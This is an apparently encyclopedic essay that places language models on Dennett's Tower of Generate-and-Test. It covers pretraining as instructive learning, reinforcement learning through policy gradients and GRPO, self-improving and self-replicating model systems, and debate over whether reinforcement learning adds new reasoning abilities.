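# Where Language Models Sit on Dennett's Tower of Generate-and-Test

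## Dennett's four kinds of creature

The Tower of Generate-and-Test sorts minds into four levels by how they find good moves. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) gave the scheme its best-known form in the 1990s. A Darwinian creature gets all its good moves from natural selection. A Skinnerian creature tries things out and repeats what worked. A Popperian creature tests actions in its head before acting, and a Gregorian creature thinks with tools that others have made, especially words. In Dennett's scheme, each level builds on the one below.

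Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fit this picture awkwardly. They work in language, the chief tool of the top level, and Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, credit them with remarkable proficiency at a broad range of language tasks, some of which people have long treated as hallmarks of human intelligence. Yet little in their history resembles the lower levels. Natural selection did not weed out bad instincts in their ancestors, and their training begins with text that people wrote, not with actions of their own. In the Sentience Institute's *Raphaël Millière on large language models* (2023), Millière makes the related criticism that a more human-like system would, he thinks, have to learn as babies do, by testing hypotheses on the world and taking in the feedback. So either the models reached the top level by another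 route, or they are not on it in Dennett's sense. Deciding between these requires a fairly exact account of the levels and of language models.

### Why generate-and-test

Generate-and-test means producing variants, checking them against some standard and keeping those that pass. The name comes from AI programming, where it describes a common design in which one part of a program, the generator, produces candidate solutions and another part, the tester, accepts or rejects them by stored criteria. In *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (1975), Dennett argued that no adequate explanation of intelligence can do without generate-and-test.

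The law of effect is the psychologist Edward Thorndike's principle that animals repeat actions that turn out well and abandon the others. Behaviourism was built on it, and Dennett wanted to save the principle in the 1970s, when behaviourism was losing its hold on psychology. He argued that psychology has to explain why behaviour is so generally adaptive without assuming something already intelligent, such as a wise Creator or a clever little man (a "homunculus") at the control panel of the nervous system, because that intelligence would itself need explaining. Natural selection is the model for this kind of explanation. It explains why wings and eyes look designed without assuming any purposes in the world. Variants arise blindly, and some leave more offspring than others. The law of effect describes a similar process within a single lifetime, with actions in the place of organisms.

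So far this is the behaviourists' position, which Dennett thought too weak. As he notes in the reprint of the paper in the 1981 edition of *Brainstorms*, people and even monkeys often settle on a good course of action without any earlier reward for it. A behaviourist can always rescue the law by inventing a reward after the fact, such as a "curiosity drive" that exploration satisfies. Dennett calls this begging small questions to avoid begging the big one. He instead moves the selection inside the animal. He supposes that some animals have an "inner environment", which he defines only as any internal region that can affect, and be affected by, the parts of the brain that might come to control behaviour. Mutation produces many such regions. Most are useless or harmful, but a few happen to favour the candidate actions that would also work in the real world, and natural selection keeps the animals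 that have them. This process requires no intelligence, yet it produces animals that can choose well among actions they have never performed.

Dennett argues that AI research also arrives at generate-and-test, but from the opposite direction. The programmer starts with an imaginary committee of clever homunculi, splits each into several stupider ones, and repeats this until a machine can do every remaining job. If the program then runs, it contains no unexplained intelligence. The finished design very often includes a generator and a tester.

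The argument does not quite establish Dennett's "must". *Brainstorms* concedes that Darwin's theory may not be the only possible non-circular account of design, only the only one anyone has found. That is a good reason to prefer the theory, but it does not justify ruling out all others. In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), Dennett still held that something like natural selection has to recur in any non-circular account of learning or intelligence, but he offered no new argument for this claim.

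The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, states Dennett's claim as follows: a generate-and-test process lies at the *bottom* of every adaptive improvement. A dog that learns that a bell comes before food has learned something useful without trying out any action, but this is consistent with Dennett's claim because natural selection built the capacity to learn such things. The claim therefore allows for learning that is not itself trial and error, provided that whatever does the learning owes its good design to earlier trial and error. For a language model, that earlier trial and error might well have been done by the people who built it and the people who wrote its training text.

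### The four levels

Dennett set out the tower in a lecture, *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), then in two books, *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996). He calls it "outrageously oversimplified" in all three, and by 2018 he was calling the four kinds of creature cartoons. The differences between them can be shown by how each deals with an unfamiliar food that may be poisonous. Dennett uses a rat in this position to illustrate the Popperian level, and the example extends easily to the other three.

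A Darwinian creature meets the new food with a response determined by its genes. Natural selection fixed its behaviour, and its own experience doesn't change it. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes blindly generate variants. The environment tests them by killing the creatures that respond wrongly, and the survivors' genes carry the resulting design. Imagine a population of insects in which only some have an inborn dislike of bitter tastes. If the bitter plants are poisonous, the insects without the dislike die young, and after many deaths over enough generations every insect has it, though none of them learned it.

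This process left some organisms with behaviour that events during their lives could still adjust. That is no advantage by itself, since an animal whose habits drift at random is no better off than one whose habits are fixed. Dennett says the animal also needs built-in reinforcers, internal signals that raise or lower the chance of its repeating what it has just done. These signals must favour helpful actions, because an animal with the signals reversed would be doomed. He named animals with the right reinforcers Skinnerian creatures, after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. Such a creature generates actions more or less blindly, their consequences test them by setting off the reinforcers, and the creature keeps a changed disposition. For example, it nibbles a new food, feels ill, and is less inclined to nibble it again, though it may need several bouts of illness before it stops. A mistake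 usually causes only a stomach ache, but the creature can't learn from one that kills it.

The tester has also changed, because nausea and pain now do some of the selecting that death used to do. This harms the animal much less, but it is also less reliable, because a signal inside the body can be wrong about the world. Dennett describes this as a kind of delegation, in which death's selective function passed to pain and more of the environment's selecting can move inside the organism.

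That further step produces the Popperian creature, which rejects the food before taking a bite. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that this improvement "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". The creature generates possible actions, tests them in its inner environment, and carries out the one that survives, so a bad idea does it almost no harm. Dennett points out that the inner environment has to contain a lot of information about the outer one, or the preselection would be no better than chance. It need not be a replica, though. An imaginary stove doesn't have to be hot, as long as the creature has information about stoves in a form that stops it from touching a real one.

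Dennett describes a rat that eats a new food, is injected with a drug that makes it vomit, and then avoids anything that looks and smells like that food. *Kinds of Minds* treats this as a Popperian filter: the animal considers the food, its body reacts with disgust, and the animal rejects it. The book also describes infants who have just learned to crawl and refuse to cross a pane of glass above a visible drop, although they have never fallen. Both filters are wrong in these cases (the glass would hold, and the drug made the rat ill), but they err on the safe side.

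The rat is a weaker example than it looks, because by 2018 Dennett had moved this sort of one-shot food aversion to somewhere between the Skinnerian and Popperian levels. He thought it had a Popperian rationale but was a crude substitute for a real model of the world, and easy to fool. Better evidence comes from maze experiments of the 1930s and 1940s, which Dennett also reports. Experimenters let rats wander through a maze with no food or other reward. When they later put in something the rats valued, those rats found it much faster than rats that were new to the maze. No reward had reinforced any route during the wandering, so the rats must have learned about the layout and used that information later. By tests of this general kind, a very wide range of animals count as Popperian, including mammals, birds, reptiles and fish. Dennett suspects that purely Skinnerian creatures, if there are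 any, are simple invertebrates such as sea slugs.

Dennett allows the information to come from inheritance, experience or second-hand sources. Flight simulators let pilots try out manoeuvres without dying, but he says it would be "equally Popperian" to have pilots read a book about the emergencies they might meet, even if the training were less effective. This matters a good deal for language models, which got nearly everything they have from reading.

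The last animal is a person who has been told that the berries are poisonous. She can avoid them even if neither she nor her ancestors ever got ill from eating them. Dennett calls her a Gregorian creature, after the psychologist Richard Gregory, who held that a well-made tool gives intelligence to its user. The most important tools here are mind tools, which are words, notations, methods or devices from a culture that make their user better at finding good moves. According to Dennett, they improve both the generator and the tester. With the right words, she can think of boiling the berries or looking them up in a field guide, and she can reject a plan because it conflicts with something she read years ago. What survives the testing is now partly stored outside any one person's head, as a name, a recipe or a warning, and other people can copy it. Dennett makes the Darwinian point that new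 designs take a lot of work and copies take little. She can learn from other people, who have already made most of the mistakes, but she has to trust her sources, and an error in the field guide will mislead everyone who relies on it.

Dennett adds science as a final step, in which people make their mistakes in public so that others can help correct them. In *Walterian Creatures*, the roboticist Alan Winfield (2007) lists "scientific creatures" as a separate level.

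### What it means for one level to rest on another

The claim that each level of the tower rests on the one below can be historical. In Godfrey-Smith's version, one cognitive mechanism must evolve before another, or at least always has. Dennett is only loosely committed to this claim. He writes in *Kinds of Minds* that the levels almost certainly don't match clearly defined periods, because different lineages took the steps at different times and in overlapping ways. Other writers doubt the order itself.

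It can also be a claim about construction, which matters more to Dennett's argument. A Skinnerian creature needs reinforcers that steer it the right way, and natural selection supplies them. A Popperian creature needs an inner environment that resembles the outer one in the relevant respects. Natural selection can provide that too, and in *Brainstorms* Dennett adds that conditioning can go on improving it during the animal's life, so that the animal learns how to learn. When a child picks up the words for owning, giving and hiding, Dennett says, they fit into places already partly built for them. The 1975 argument requires this dependence because every tester has to get its good sense from somewhere, and if no simpler process supplied it, the explanation is incomplete. The claim about construction can also apply to a machine, which has no place in evolutionary history.

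A second ambiguity is whether the categories are exclusive, so that an animal that becomes Skinnerian stops being Darwinian, or nested, so that it stays Darwinian and gains a new ability. Godfrey-Smith thinks that Dennett mostly writes as if they were exclusive, and phrases like "merely Skinnerian" can give that impression. But Dennett's definitions are nested. He calls Skinnerian creatures a "subset" of Darwinian creatures in the 1994 lecture and again in 1995, and he calls Gregorian creatures a "sub-sub-subset". *Kinds of Minds* says outright that human beings are Darwinian, Skinnerian and Popperian all at once. Winfield also reads him this way.

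The nested reading is better for language models, as long as the nesting isn't built into the definitions. If every Gregorian creature were Skinnerian by definition, nobody could ask whether a system might have the top level without the lower ones. Godfrey-Smith allows a creature to belong to several levels, but treats whether the higher levels always come with the lower ones as an empirical question. "Darwinian" then refers to whatever natural selection has fixed in a creature, and a creature with nothing else is *merely* Darwinian.

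### How developers make a language model, and how people use it

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights and an enormous amount of human writing, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words).

In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token. It takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might follow. The training program then computes a penalty, normally −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 brings a penalty of about 0.69, and 0.01 brings about 4.6. The program calculates, for each weight, which direction of small change would reduce the penalty, changes all the weights slightly,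 and goes on to the next batch of text. After trillions of tokens, the developers have a base model, which can continue almost any text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add three more questions, as an exam paper would.

Reinforcement learning comes later, often after a shorter round of imitation on sample conversations. The network writes whole outputs, frequently several for the same request, and each output gets a score. The score may come from people's ratings, from a second network that has learned to predict those ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use this stage to turn a base model into a helpful assistant and to improve the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that many models write before they answer.

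After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use. The network processes its context, which is all the text available to it, and produces probabilities for the next token. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the context and runs the network again. Anything new in a conversation is therefore in the context, and the network is unchanged when the conversation ends. The product people talk to also includes more than the network. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, describes products like ChatGPT as an application linked to a network trained to complete human text.

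### Three candidates for a place on the tower

Dennett does not appear to have placed language models on the tower, although he discussed AI shortly before his death in Carter's *Daniel Dennett's last interview* (2024). Anyone placing them there must first decide what to place.

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warns that people tend to see the systems around these models as more human-like than they are, and in doing so he distinguishes a model from the system that contains it. Placing language models on Dennett's tower requires a further distinction between the training process, the trained network and the deployed agent. In the training process, a training program uses data and scores to change the network's weights over weeks or months. The trained network is the result, with its weights fixed. The deployed agent is that network in use, together with its context,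 its tools and any notes it has stored.

The simplest question the tower raises is whether a language model learns from its mistakes, and the answer differs for the training process, the trained network and the deployed agent. The training process does something of the kind, since errors and low scores change the weights. The trained network can give the same wrong answer a million times without changing. A deployed agent can learn within a session. If it runs a command that fails while writing software, the error message enters its context and the next command is different. In a new session, it may well run the failing command again unless it left itself a note. Someone who says that language models learn by trial and error and someone who says that they cannot learn at all may therefore both be right, because they may be describing different parts of the system.

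An older thought experiment of Dennett's helps to show why the choice matters. In *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?* (2001), he imagines that a Dr. Frankenstein builds a robot called Spakesheare, which types out a play, *Spamlet*. For Dennett, who counts as the author depends on where the design work took place. If the whole text was in the robot's memory from the start, Frankenstein wrote the play and the robot is a fancy word processor. If Frankenstein gave it only a stock of pseudo-memories and an urge to write, and the robot then produced scraps of plot, criticised them, threw most of them away and built on the rest, a good part of the authorship is the robot's. There are many cases in between, including a robot that merely corrects the spelling. People's uses of a single trained network cover much the same range, from a chatbot reciting a well-known sonnet, where the search for the words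 ended centuries ago, to an agent that does part of the search as it runs, by writing a program, running it, reading the error and trying something else.

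## Pretraining and the Darwinian level

In *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026) put language models on the lowest level of Dennett's tower. They think pretraining is a very fast kind of evolution and that calling it learning is a mistake.

Their argument addresses a dispute in linguistics. Children pick up grammatical rules that nobody teaches them. A Dutch child knows that *dat is* ("that is") can shrink to *das* in *das goed*, but not at the end of *ik weet wat dat is*. English similarly allows "that's good" but not "I know what that's". Noam Chomsky argued that children must be born with a universal grammar that shapes how they acquire a language. Language models seem to master many such rules without one, and some researchers, including the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi, think this refutes Chomsky.

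Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro reply that the comparison conflates maturation, learning and evolution. In maturation, exposure to speech triggers an inborn faculty, which then develops by itself. Learning is gradual and depends entirely on exposure. Evolution is "blind variation and environmental selection operating over populations across generations". If pretraining is evolution, a trained network corresponds to what a newborn inherits, and we can learn nothing from its success about how a child gets from birth to fluent speech.

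In their analogy, the population is the space of possible weight settings. The random starting weights provide the first variation, and each update is both a small mutation and a tiny generation. The training text is the environment, and selection is based on prediction error. A model "survives" if it predicts well and "dies" otherwise, though they say these words are their own metaphors. Later training on human ratings adds another filter, which they compare to sexual selection.

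They also argue that the timescale of pretraining is closer to evolution than to a childhood, because a person would need about 2,855 years of non-stop reading to get through the data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They got this figure by asking ChatGPT-5. Even if it is right, it measures how much text a single imagined reader would get through, not a number of generations. They add that a model goes through more generations of selection than the whole history of life on Earth, which can't be right if a generation is one of their "billions" of updates. Life is more than three billion years old, and a line of bacteria dividing only once a day would have passed a trillion generations long ago.

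They deny that pretraining is learning partly because the word suggests consciousness, intentions and experience, which they don't think language models have. They also point out that a network in pretraining is not an agent receiving rewards for its actions, so it isn't Skinnerian. That seems right, but it rules out only one kind of learning. Their own definition of learning, a gradual process that depends on exposure, describes pretraining rather well.

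### What a single update does

Whether pretraining is a form of selection depends on how the weights change. Suppose a network has only three tokens to choose from. After "The rat avoided the", it gives *food* a probability of 0.5, *trap* 0.3 and *light* 0.2, and the next token in the training text is *light*.

The network computes a score *z* for each token and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). If *c* is the correct token, the penalty is

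*L* = −log *p*_c = −*z*_c + log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The gradient says how fast the penalty rises as each score rises. Differentiating the formula, as *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) does in an appendix, gives

∂*L*/∂*z*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ,

where *y*ᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others. In other words, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the target. The training program moves each score in the opposite direction. The last column below shows the probabilities after a step of size 1 on the scores themselves.

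| Token | Probability | Target | Gradient | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *food* | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| *trap* | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| *light* | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.46 |

The penalty falls from 1.61 to 0.78. A real training program can't set the scores directly, so it works backwards from these three numbers through the layers of the network to the weights.

Given the network's current probabilities, the next word of the text determines the direction and size of the change for every option, including the two that don't appear in the text. The program never picks a token, so the network never tries *food* and finds out that it was wrong. This is instructive learning, in which the input determines how the learner changes. In selective learning, the learner tries variants and keeps some based on the results. The lecture slides *Evaluative Feedback Week #2* similarly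 distinguish instructive feedback, which gives the correct action whatever the learner did, from evaluative feedback, which depends entirely on what the learner did.

A network could be trained by something much closer to natural selection. One could make a hundred copies of it, change each copy's weights at random, measure each copy's penalty on the same text, and breed the next hundred from the best. The text would be used only to rank the copies. Pretraining involves a single network, and the change to its weights is far from blind, because the program calculates it to reduce the penalty. The program normally keeps the change without checking whether it helped. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro get their population by counting every *possible* setting of the weights, but a setting that no network ever has can't compete or leave descendants.

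Pretraining starts from random weights, and the order of the text is usually random too, so two runs produce somewhat different networks. This is variation without selection unless someone compares the runs and discards the worse one. Developers do something like that when they test designs and settings on small networks before a large run. That is real generate-and-test, but the developers are doing it, and they select a recipe for training.

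### Could pretraining still be trial and reward?

One objection to drawing the line this sharply is mathematical. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) rewrites the pretraining update as a case of reinforcement learning in which the network receives a reward of 1/*p* for choosing the correct token, where *p* is the probability it gave that token, and nothing for choosing any other.

In the example, a network learning by trial and error would output *light* one time in five and receive a reward of 5 each time it did. The reward makes each of those updates five times as large, so the average update over many tries exactly equals the one pretraining makes in a single step.

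I don't think this makes pretraining a case of trial and error. The imagined learner wastes four tries out of five, and whoever gives the reward must already know the correct token. Trial and error is most useful when a tester can recognise success but can't specify it in advance, as when a program passes its tests. Reinforcement learning can handle such cases because its update applies to a token the network itself picked and is multiplied by a score. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) derives this update and shows that it otherwise has the same form.

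In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) describe next-token training as reward and punishment "in a mathematical sense" and connect it to natural selection. They imagine a simple learner that picks a response at random and gives it more weight if it succeeds. If we read the weights as population shares, the same dynamics describe successful types of organism becoming more common. The step in the table above can be read this way too. It multiplies the three probabilities by about 0.61, 0.74 and 2.23 and then rescales them to add up to 1, as if three types of organism had left different numbers of offspring.

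The resemblance is real, but it doesn't support the claim that networks evolve. The "population" is one network's set of probabilities for the next word, and the multipliers come from an answer already in the text. Pretraining also lacks a step that Grzankowski and colleagues' learner has to take, which is to act before finding out whether it was right.

### What is left of the analogy

The comparison with Darwinian creatures holds in two ways. A language model goes through a very long optimisation before anyone uses it, and its weights stay fixed afterwards. Similarly, one bad meal doesn't change an insect's inborn dislike of bitter plants. A trained network with fixed weights therefore behaves like a merely Darwinian creature, although natural selection didn't produce it.

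Part of the linguistic argument therefore still holds. A network that has read for the equivalent of thousands of years is a poor model of a child, whatever we call its training. But the stronger claim, that pretraining isn't learning and so is no evidence about learning, fails if pretraining is instructive learning. At most, the success of language models shows that *some* learner can get much of grammar from an enormous amount of text. Even that learner doesn't start from nothing, as van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro rightly say, because the network's design, which they call a "digital genome", favours some patterns over others.

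They also propose a test of whether pretraining has given a model something like universal grammar. If it has, the model should learn a new human language from relatively little data but struggle, as people do, with an invented language that breaks the principles of universal grammar. Such a language might form negatives by putting "not" after the third word of every sentence, whatever the sentence's structure.

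The test has to start from a pretrained model. Experiments that train small models from scratch on impossible languages don't test the prediction directly, because in the analogy a network with random weights has not evolved yet. They can show which languages the network's design favours, but not what pretraining adds. Even a clear success with a pretrained model would leave the main question open, because a network that had acquired its habits by instructive learning would probably also find a language easier if it resembled the ones it knew.

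They also suggest a harder test, using noun phrases so rare that practically no text contains them but which native speakers judge consistently. They don't report running either test, but they did informally ask Google's Gemini about the Dutch contraction. Gemini distinguished the good sentence from the bad one and gave a structural explanation. This is weak evidence about its grammar, because linguists write about examples like this and Gemini may have been trained on that writing.

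### Humean creatures

Dennett's tower has no separate level for instructive learning. Godfrey-Smith adds one between the Darwinian and Skinnerian levels for what he calls Humean creatures, which learn which events go together. They are named after David Hume, who held that ideas that occur together come to prompt each other. Psychologists call this kind of learning classical conditioning, and the standard example is Pavlov's dogs, which learned that a bell came before food.

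A very simple mechanism can condition a dog to salivate at a bell. Suppose a food neuron fires when food arrives and triggers a salivation neuron. A bell neuron fires at the sound of the bell but has only a weak link to the salivation neuron. When bell and food come together, the bell and salivation neurons fire together, which strengthens the link between them until the bell alone makes the dog salivate. This counts as instructive because the order of events in the world determined which link was strengthened. The dog didn't try out several responses to the bell and keep the best, and it needed no reward signal.

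Godfrey-Smith argues that an animal could learn usefully in this way even if it were completely unable to tell good outcomes from bad ones. What it could learn to do would be limited, though. If it presses a lever by accident and food appears, it may come to expect food after the next press, but that expectation gives it no reason to press again. A Skinnerian creature presses again because the first press had a good outcome.

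Classical conditioning is also more widespread than learning from reward. In the survey of invertebrates that he uses, every group known to learn from the consequences of its actions can also learn by classical conditioning, but some groups are known to learn only by classical conditioning. Even a nematode worm with 302 neurons can learn this way. He is cautious about the gaps in the survey, because researchers may have used the wrong stimuli or not published negative results, but he thinks evolution probably built Humean creatures first. If so, the first kind of learning that natural selection produced was not another form of selection. That would be compatible with Dennett's general claim, but it would break the sequence in which each new level is a new form of generate-and-test.

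Pretraining fits this description much better than it fits the Darwinian one. The network receives a sequence of events it did not cause and learns which ones predict which others. Like a conditioned animal, it learns more from events it did not expect. If the network already gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, the gradient for that token is only −0.01 and the update changes little. Similarly, an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that experimenters then add to the light.

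The comparison fails in some important ways:

- **The response.** Pavlov's dogs already salivated at food, and conditioning attached this old response to a new signal. A network with random weights has no useful responses to reassign, so pretraining has to build its whole repertoire.
- **What the learner picks up.** A link between a bell and food is far simpler than the rule for contracting *dat is*, which depends on the structure of the sentence. Animals aren't limited to simple links either. In one experiment, rats had a sweet drink that tasted of both orange and lime, and then an unsweetened drink that tasted only of lime. Afterwards they liked orange more than rats whose lime drink had been sweet, as if they had worked out where the sugar came from.
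- **Prediction and action.** A Humean animal can expect food after a lever press and still have no reason to press. A base model writes simply because software picks tokens from its predictions. The events it predicts are things people wrote, so predicting them well comes close to imitating the writers.
- **When learning stops.** A dog can go on being conditioned all its life, while a network's weights stay fixed once training ends.

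So the training process is roughly Humean, with far more powerful machinery, while the trained network is closer to a merely Darwinian creature.

### Systems that do have populations

Some systems built from language models do have variation, inheritance and selection. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Its name comes partly from an older theoretical idea, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead of proving that they are improvements.

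The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with fixed weights plus some code that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring, though even weak agents have some chance of being picked. The parent reads the logs of its own past attempts, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to produce a child. The child then takes a coding test, and it joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

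After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in a sample from SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming problems in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best SWE-bench agent had ancestors that scored worse than their own parents, so a system that always built on the current best might have missed it. Versions without the archive, or in which the original agent made all the changes, did worse. The improvements also carried over to another language model. When the researchers swapped in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%.

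This is a real population, but the variation isn't blind, because each parent studies its failures before proposing a change. The process also evolves only the code around the network, not the network's weights. Zhang and colleagues add that the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive are fixed, that a single SWE-bench run takes about two weeks, and that the results fell short of the best closed systems of the time. The design also assumes that an agent that is better at coding tests is better at improving itself.

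*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) comes closer to natural selection. Each organism has a "genome", a short text that is also a computer program. Running the program builds a small language model and trains it, by ordinary next-token prediction, to reproduce the text. The model then writes out the text one character at a time, sometimes getting one wrong. These errors are the mutations, and nothing steers them towards improvement. The copies become the genomes of the next generation.

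Hintze gave each organism in a population of 100 the same amount of computation, to use first on its own training and then on producing offspring. He drew the next generation at random from all the offspring, with no separate score for quality. He deliberately started with a poor copier, a network of about 27,000 weights that reproduced its genome exactly only 5.5% of the time. After 16 generations, the figure was 92%. Two mutations caused the improvement, each by deleting a line break in the genome and so disabling the two lines it had separated. One widened the network and the other made it learn faster. All 88 working organisms in the last generation carried both.

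In Hintze's experiment, next-token training is how an organism *develops* from its genome, while evolution is a clearly different process that happens between one trained network and the next. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro instead put evolution inside the training run.

He also tried using the weights themselves as the genome, so that each organism copied its weights with small random changes. He set up 100 populations at each of four mutation rates and ran them for up to 5,000 generations, selecting for a simple task of catching some falling blocks and avoiding others. The working organisms improved from 50% correct to only 57–60% on average. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful changes built up faster than selection removed them. Twelve survived by disabling the line of code that caused mutations. Their copies were then perfect, so they could no longer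 evolve, and the same is true of an ordinary language model copied from one computer to another.

Hintze is cautious about how far the results extend. Another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the first genomes, so the experiments don't show how such a replicator could arise without a designer. The evolving networks were also tiny and had learned little beyond their own genomes. When he trained a new "child" network on the output of a real but small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the child learned to copy the genome almost perfectly. But after 2 billion tokens it had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. By his estimate, training one population of 100 children on 10 billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

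## Reinforcement learning and the Skinnerian level

Whether language models have a Skinnerian level depends on what counts as Skinnerian learning. Pretraining might suggest that they don't, because it never lets a network act and find out what happens. Millière's complaint that they don't learn as babies do points the same way. Godfrey-Smith gives a usable test. Reward or punishment has to change an animal's dispositions, so that it acts differently the next time it meets that kind of situation. It isn't enough for the animal to pull back while something is shocking it, or to keep going while something tastes good.

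A base model fails this test because nothing it wrote ever had a result that changed its weights. It may predict very well how people react to touching a hot stove, but it would have learned this from written accounts in its training text.

Developers rarely stop at the base model, though, and the next stage of training looks much more like Skinner's.

### How a score changes the weights

In reinforcement learning, a network with weights θ receives a request *x* and writes an output *y*, which then gets a score *r*. The simplest version of the policy-gradient rule, which turns the score into a change in the weights, is

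Δθ = η (*r* − *b*) ∇θ log π_θ(*y* | *x*).

Here π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability the network gave to the output it wrote, and ∇θ log π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that output more likely. The baseline *b* is usually an estimate of the average score, and η sets the size of the step. The training program moves the weights in that direction if the output scored above the baseline, and in the opposite direction if it scored below. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with an extra penalty that keeps the network from drifting too far from its starting point.

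This is very close to the law of effect written as an equation. It differs from the instructive learning of pretraining because it does not contain the correct answer.

A common way to get the baseline is to have the network try the same request several times. Suppose the request is to multiply 17 by 24, and the network's four answers end in 408, 398, 418 and 308. A checker compares each with the stored answer, 408, and gives scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. GRPO, a widely used method, subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's "advantage", which replaces (*r* − *b*) in the rule. The correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

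In the basic method, every token of an answer gets the same advantage. If the answer that reached 408 included a pointless detour, the detour becomes more likely too. Skinner reported something similar in pigeons, which repeated whatever they happened to be doing when food arrived.

If all four answers are wrong, every score equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the network learns nothing from them. Selection can only keep a correct answer if the network generates one. On hard problems, all four answers are often wrong. For example, a network that solves a problem one time in a hundred will fail all four tries about 96% of the time.

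Some versions of the rule can learn from a group like this. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give each wrong answer a score of −1 and keep the group's mean from cancelling it, so the program makes all the wrong answers less likely. Some of the freed probability may go to a correct answer, but the update doesn't identify one. Punishment works similarly, discouraging a behaviour without showing the animal a better one.

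The training process therefore has a Skinnerian level. The network generates answers, the checker tests them, and the changed weights are the lasting disposition that Godfrey-Smith's test requires. Unlike the tries of Dennett's Skinnerian creature, the network's are far from blind. A network trained on a lot of arithmetic will propose 398 and hardly ever "purple". The reinforcer is also outside the learner, in a checker that developers wrote, whereas an animal inherits reinforcers such as nausea and pain.

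Dennett opens his 1975 paper with the poet Paul Valéry's remark that it takes two to invent anything, one to make up combinations and the other to choose. Valéry gave most of the credit for genius to the chooser. In the multiplication example, the chooser is a line of code that compares two numbers, so the generator, and hence pretraining, seems to deserve nearly all the credit.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

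Some writers on animal learning, including Godfrey-Smith, reserve the term "operant conditioning" for learning that adds new behaviour to an animal's repertoire. They distinguish it from learning that only changes how often, or in what setting, the animal does something it could already do. AI researchers have been arguing over the same distinction in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check decides whether a piece of code or an answer to a maths problem is right.

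The best-known case for the sceptical side is that of Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared networks before and after such training, and asked how many problems each could solve given *k* tries. If a network solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, the chance of at least one success is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

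A made-up case with two problems shows why the number of tries matters. Before training, the network solves each problem on 2% of tries. Training raises its success on problem A to 60% but lowers its success on problem B to zero.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try, before training | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| One try, after training | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| 256 tries, before training | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
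| 256 tries, after training | 100% | 0% | 50% |

On a single try, training looks like a triumph. With 256 tries, the untrained network solves twice as many problems.

Yue and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning, using several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and one Llama model. The trained models solved more problems when given few tries at each, but the base models matched and then surpassed them when the number of tries reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 tries. In one training run, the success rate on a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while the success rate over 256 tries fell.

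With 256 tries, a network might get some answers right by guessing. For programs, this is nearly impossible because the code has to pass all its tests. For maths, the researchers read the reasoning traces behind the correct answers to the hardest problems that the networks could solve. The base model had solved 25 such problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and for 24 of them at least one trace was sound. The researchers also found that the base model already gave a fairly high probability to the trained network's answers, although they checked this on only two competition problems.

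Imitation did better than reinforcement learning. A network trained to copy the reasoning traces of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model however many tries each was given. In Dennett's terms, copying another model's design work added more than learning by trial and reward did.

#### How rare is absent?

Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would solve every problem given an astronomical number of tries. "Already in the base model" must therefore mean something like "common enough to turn up in a realistic number of tries", and the answer to the dispute depends partly on how many tries count as realistic.

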